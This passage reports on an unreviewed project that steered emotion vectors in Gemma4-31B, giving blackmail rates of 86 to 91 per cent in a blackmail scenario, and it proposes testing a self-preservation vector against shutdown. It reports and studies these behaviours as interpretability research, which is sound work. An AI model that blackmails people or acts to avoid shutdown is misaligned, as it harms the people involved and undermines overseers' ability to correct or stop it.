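*Gemotions*, a project that has not been peer reviewed, tried to repeat the study on Google's Gemma4-31B and got much weaker results. It built vectors for the same 171 emotions from 171,000 stories written by a Gemini model. In its version of the blackmail scenario, the unsteered model blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs. Adding "desperate" raised this to 89 per cent, subtracting "calm" raised it to 91 per cent, and adding "calm" lowered it to 82 per cent. All three changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 runs per condition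 they could easily be due to chance. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, but it doesn't explain why adding "calm" lowered the rate so little.

Neither study tested a vector for the wish to keep running. Researchers could build one in the same way, from stories about people who want to go on living, and see whether steering with it made an agent accept a lower score on a dull job to avoid being shut down. If it did, the representation could drive self-preservation. Researchers could conclude that the model had adopted the motive only if the agent also made that choice without steering and stopped making it when they suppressed the vector.
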